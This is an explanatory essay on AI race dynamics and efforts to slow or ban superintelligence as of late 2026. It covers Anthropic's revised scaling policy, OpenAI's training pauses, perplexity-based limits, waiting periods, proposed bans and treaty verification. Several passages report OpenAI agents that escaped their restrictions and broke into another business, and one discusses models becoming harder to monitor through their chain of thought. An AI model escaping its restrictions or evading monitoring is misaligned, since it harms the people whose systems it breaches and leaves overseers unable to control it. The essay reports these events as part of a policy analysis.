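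Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second promise is also easy to escape because it applies only if all relevant competitors meet the standard. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says Anthropic would find it very hard to know what safeguards its competitors have, so a stricter promise could force it into a costly pause that nobody thinks is useful. He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry. In that game, both players would rather both hold back than both race, but Karnofsky thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat any pause as an opportunity.

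If he is right, trust between companies won't be enough. A company that would rather race than have everyone hold back won't keep an agreement just because it is sure the others will. Somebody would have to change its mind about the danger, or a government would have to force it to hold back.

Karnofsky also argues that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The new policy requires regular risk reports, and Anthropic can report a high risk without automatically having to stop. Williams and Freund, whose initial reaction was "rather negative", came to accept the change partly for this reason. But they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with an unacceptable risk, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to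 weaken their own promises.

Critics who commented on Karnofsky's post called the change a broken promise. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another pointed out that Amodei and others stand to gain a great deal of money if the company keeps going. A third objected to treating political will as outside AI companies' control, since their leaders help create it and could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

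That last criticism is the most damaging. Anthropic's reasoning describes race dynamics fairly, but it also perpetuates them. Every developer that decides it can't stop until the others do gives them another reason to decide the same. Williams and Freund add that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic has since proposed legislation to limit the pace of development.

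### OpenAI's complaint

OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It gives the example of September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI would never have paused in a strict prisoner's dilemma, so the pause is some evidence against that model. The evidence isn't strong, because OpenAI paused after one of its own agents had escaped and broken into another business, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while. We also can't tell from the pause whether OpenAI would stop for two years if safety required it.

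OpenAI has also started to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. It hopes to help establish a shared measure on which the industry can base safety standards. In the race model, though, knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger, because a company that learns it is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. In a trust dilemma, competitors need evidence that the others are holding back. A capability score can provide that only if they have agreed on a limit and can check one another's figures.

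### Does a "race to the top" work?

Amodei's answer to race dynamics is that a careful company can lead the others to be more careful. He says that when someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

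Some safety practices have spread among developers. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that now have one. Some developers have also added filters meant to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

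But Anthropic admits that other parts of the plan failed. It had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had reached that threshold. One trial of whether AI helps people with biological laboratory work took so long that more powerful models came out before it finished.

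Amodei acknowledges "a real tension", because leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks the influence isn't worth the acceleration. He argues that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers even the top "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says the effect is weaker.

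The 2013 race model gives rough numbers for both sides of this dispute. With $\mu = 2$, full hostility and no knowledge of capabilities, four teams face a 50% risk of disaster. A fifth team raises it to 60%, which supports thezvi. But if the fifth team invents and publishes methods that halve the speed every team loses to safety, the effect is the same as doubling $\mu$, and the risk falls to 20%. A careful newcomer can therefore make everyone safer if it greatly reduces how much safety slows teams down.

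So far, the safety practices that have spread seem to be the ones that slow developers down only a little. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice would slow the industry. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at comparable or lower cost, and it doesn't promise to delay a model for this purpose. Its promise to pause would have slowed it a lot, and it dropped that promise before ever having to keep it. A race to the top can probably get developers to adopt filters, reports and better tests. It is much less likely to get them to accept a long delay, if safety turns out to require one.

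### "China would build it first"

One reason Amodei gives for not stopping is the danger that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar argument against a moratorium from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The institute pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

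Katzke and Futerman show how the argument could persuade a government that takes extinction seriously. Suppose American leaders are 90% sure they could control a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, building is the safer choice, because it carries a 10% risk of disaster rather than 20%.

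The calculation assumes that building first would stop China from building its own system. China might still build one with stolen research, as the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb with the help of secrets from the Manhattan Project. If the United States faced its own 10% risk and still had a 20% chance of a bad outcome from China, the total risk would be 28%.

It also treats the 20% as fixed. Chinese leaders can make the same calculation about the United States, and they have more reason to race if it is racing. If a verifiable agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, holding back would become the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman think verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That assumption was more natural in 2024 than it is now, because leading companies now use the same families of models for AI research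 that they sell to customers.

People who aren't responsible for national power might also reject the idea that Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction. If dominance were half as bad, and a Chinese project always led to dominance and never to loss of control, the two choices would be equally bad. A race could also cause a disaster before anyone won it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

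Even if the argument is sound, it justifies only staying ahead of China. It doesn't explain why American companies have to race one another, since their own government could slow all of them at once. Amodei accepts part of this. According to thezvi, he thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

thezvi wants him to go further and say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. Amodei hasn't said. If his answer is yes, rivals are what stand in the way, and an agreement they could trust would remove his reason for going ahead. If it is no, he would want to go ahead even without any rivals, and he would have to defend that choice by the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely.

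## Attempts to slow, limit or forbid superintelligence

A company that builds dangerous AI only because its rivals would build it anyway should welcome rules that apply to every company. By December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both proposed such rules. Other people wanted governments to forbid superintelligence.

### Slowing down

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when developers, in one country or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown to give safety work time to catch up, though he expected progress to "still seem fast".

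OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, both times after its agents had broken out of their restrictions. It says it used the September pause for safety and security work. The company itself decided when to end each pause.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't going well enough. The delay did not follow an incident. The company moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

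Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running away.

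The comparison is good because a fixed wait matters most when AI is improving fastest. Suppose one new generation of AI takes four and a half months to build, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Doublings of software quality sped up at that rate in Chan and colleagues' example. The table shows how long several generations would take if all progress stopped during each wait.

| Generations | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
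|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 months | 18 months | 27 months | 33 months |
| 12 | 18 months | 24 months | 42 months | 54 months |
| 24 | 19 months | 30 months | 66 months | 90 months |

The last 12 generations arrive in less than a month without a wait, but take three years with a 90-day wait. The table overstates the benefit, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. Amodei's legal wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements instead of one large one.

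### Is 14 days enough?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's offer to slow down so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If Anthropic loses control after six more generations, and nothing happens during the waits, its rule of waiting 14 days per generation would gain humanity 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop the car.

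By the same arithmetic, a 90-day wait would gain about a year and a half. But Häggström complains that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and thezvi and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument.

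Anthropic answers that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. That is a reason to expect less benefit from stopping, but the benefit could still be large. If four companies each had an independent 10% risk of killing everyone, one company's withdrawal would prevent nearly 600 million expected deaths. The benefit would disappear if the other three took more risks as a result, or if a less careful company took its place.

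Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, objects even to the legal version. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The table partly supports him, since even with a 90-day wait, the first six generations arrive in under three years.

Outsiders also can't check what Anthropic is doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training start. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus for investors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the post accepts that the company did move something. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is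 exempt from the 14-day rule.

Anthropic could solve that problem fairly simply by logging every job that uses a new model and showing the log to outside evaluators, who already work inside the company. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but according to Tech Trenches he doesn't say that anyone will check the 14 days.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic really wants the law that Amodei describes. In October it promoted a draft bill that would let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Amodei's November plan is much stronger and would let the government block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who likes the plan, told readers to judge the company by its actions. He predicts that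 Anthropic will keep opposing strong bills, but hopes he is wrong.

### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

On the day Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. For the first limit, OpenAI would focus on monitorability, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

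Unlike a waiting period, a limit like this would stop a developer until it solved monitoring, which could happen quickly or never.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as the main yardstick, alongside other tests. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, its average loss over $N$ tokens is

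$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. Confident mistakes raise the score a lot. If a model gave one right token a 90% chance and the next only a 10% chance, its perplexity over the two would be 3.3.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's values of $L$, which he calls log-perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that the company measured them on some of its own code held out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* lists the abilities that appeared along the way. The perplexities in the table assume natural logarithms.

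| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |

Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could make many discoveries about pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, probably too fast for monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

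Some evidence suggests that perplexity tracks a real danger. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that models built on better predictors (those with lower perplexity) can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Overseers who read the chain of thought would then see less of the reasoning that matters.

But perplexity measures only pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining, including training in reasoning, so a limit on perplexity would not have restricted it.

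Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and Mint's *Explained* lists three others. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Scores are hard to compare because companies use different data, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also attributes to Microsoft's AI chief. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which affects their scores. Measuring the loss per character would correct for this difference, but the companies would still need a shared test text that no model had trained on.

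Finally, the score can't reach zero, because part of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.6, but only a twentieth if it is 0.3. So regulators couldn't tell from the score alone how big a step a developer was about to take.

Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI exceeds people, but perplexity can't measure that either. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even quite small language models were better than people at predicting the next token, so by that measure AI passed people years ago.

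*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't. These are the hardest parts to agree on. OpenAI and Anthropic have made a start by publishing perplexity scores, but Anthropic prefers tests of capability, according to Don't Worry About the Vase.

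Regulators would also have to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project criticise similar thresholds in Amodei's plan. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

### Forbidding it

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

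So the statement leaves open the possibility of building superintelligence one day, but only with both a scientific consensus that it can be done safely and public support. It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether the public in every country has to agree. Anyone who shares Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible would expect the ban to be permanent.

In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a politician who had signed an open letter calling for an international prohibition proposed a British law that would make pursuing superintelligence illegal. The AI Security Institute could enforce it.

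In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill that goes further. According to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), it would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

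This definition of superintelligence is broader than Bostrom's. It would include a system only slightly better than people, and also a narrow one that was good enough at, say, designing viruses. That breadth makes sense for a law meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The bill's list of "precursor" characteristics may be too broad. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says the bill would also ban systems with these characteristics, which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Current models can already deceive people, so the deception criterion, read literally, could outlaw products that millions of people use, although Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

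Developers also might not know whether a system was illegal until they had built it. The bill partly deals with this by requiring companies to submit their plans before they start development. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

### How an international ban could work

Most designs for an international ban rely on computing power, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should have more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. A detailed draft treaty would work roughly like this:

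1. Each country finds its AI chips and moves any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into registered facilities.
2. Inspectors monitor those facilities and the factories that make new chips.
3. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Smaller runs above 10<sup>22</sup> are legal but monitored.
4. Countries can demand an inspection if they suspect a hidden project.
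5. Countries also restrict research that could produce superintelligence with less computing power.

An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that. Sixteen H100s would therefore need about five years to do 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, so a small unregistered cluster couldn't easily break the main limit.

The limit on research is the most intrusive part, but the treaty probably wouldn't last without it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the treaty's limit on training. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, close to another Epoch estimate, developers could legally train a model as good as GPT-4 within three years, and stronger models would follow.

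In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's own plan, countries coordinate before the United States adopts strict rules at home. The group now thinks it may be better to start with American rules. It says the US government could make American companies pace development with "essentially no further preparation".

### Would countries obey it?

Recent events give some reason to doubt that governments can keep track of chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, helped get restricted chips into China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, a loophole that American officials addressed only in November.

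A treaty would be easier to enforce than the American restrictions in one respect, because a country that signed it would let inspectors in, whereas China never agreed to the restrictions. Large projects are also harder to hide. If inspectors had an independent 20% chance each year of finding any one secret site, a project with a single site would have an 80% chance of staying hidden for the year, and one that needed ten sites would have an 11% chance. However, better methods would let a cheat manage with fewer sites.

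Ordinary people might also have to accept limits. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, a reader complained that one plan would stop her husband from ever buying a useful home computer again. Someone pointed out in reply that the plan would restrict home computers only if consumer demand for computing power grew rapidly. Governments can control uranium partly because hardly anyone wants it at home. Limits on chips would be much less popular if people needed powerful ones for ordinary work.

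Until a treaty exists, opponents of a national ban can argue that rival countries would overtake the one that stopped. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait for each generation stopped all American progress and China didn't slow down, that lead would be gone after two to four generations.

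This is a good argument against relying on national rules for long. Countries can still start with them, because one that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety while it negotiates. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping tight controls on chip exports. One of the bills he supports, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The ban could extend the American lead, but it might also make China less willing to sign an agreement.

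### Who would control the enforcers?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's plan a very dangerous idea. He objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He added that the largest companies would write the rules, since only they can afford large legal teams, and would use those rules to keep out competitors.

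Amodei's plan includes some checks on a single regulator. Don't Worry About the Vase's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Courts and state governments could then act if the federal agency became too friendly with the companies. But these checks protect people against a regulator that is too weak. Someone worried about an overly powerful regulator would want other checks, such as a right to appeal to a court and an expiry date for the regulator's powers.

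The worry is more serious for an international ban, whose enforcers would need the power to inspect buildings and restrict what scientists may study. Inspectors could count chips in large data centres without watching ordinary people, but policing research might involve watching them. Supporters of a ban can reply that a few companies already hold dangerous power. A country that owned a superintelligence could also gain far more power than any inspector, though that matters only if someone can build and control one.

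### Where governments stand in December 2026

No government has adopted a binding limit on how capable AI may become. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and mainly calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, although it leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

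The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other. It doesn't oblige either country to slow down, and Trump told the United Nations that same month that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Britain, which will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, hopes to use it to seek global action on AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was near a dangerous tipping point. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

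IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists what Burnham wants in a "Manchester Compact": human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and benefits for the public. None of these limits how capable a system may be. The summit is not until late November 2027, and Pachocki expects an avalanche of discoveries that could begin that year. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until then to act.

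Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report on a Politico analysis, says the plan will need approval from both the United States and China. The G20 agreed on AI principles in 2019, but Turobov (2025) notes in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* that they were non-binding.

The biggest change may come from Congress, where Democrats won both houses in November. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. AP says the leading proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reporting. Some lawmakers also want companies to keep a working "kill switch". A revised version of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits of recursive self-improvement.

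Democrats haven't settled on a bill, and some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI committee because they want to protect their own jurisdiction. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, about 30 more votes than the Democrats have in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Some Republicans support slowing AI down, but Sanders's permanent ban would need many more of them, as would the halt to all frontier development that a new group called Irreplaceable began campaigning for in December.
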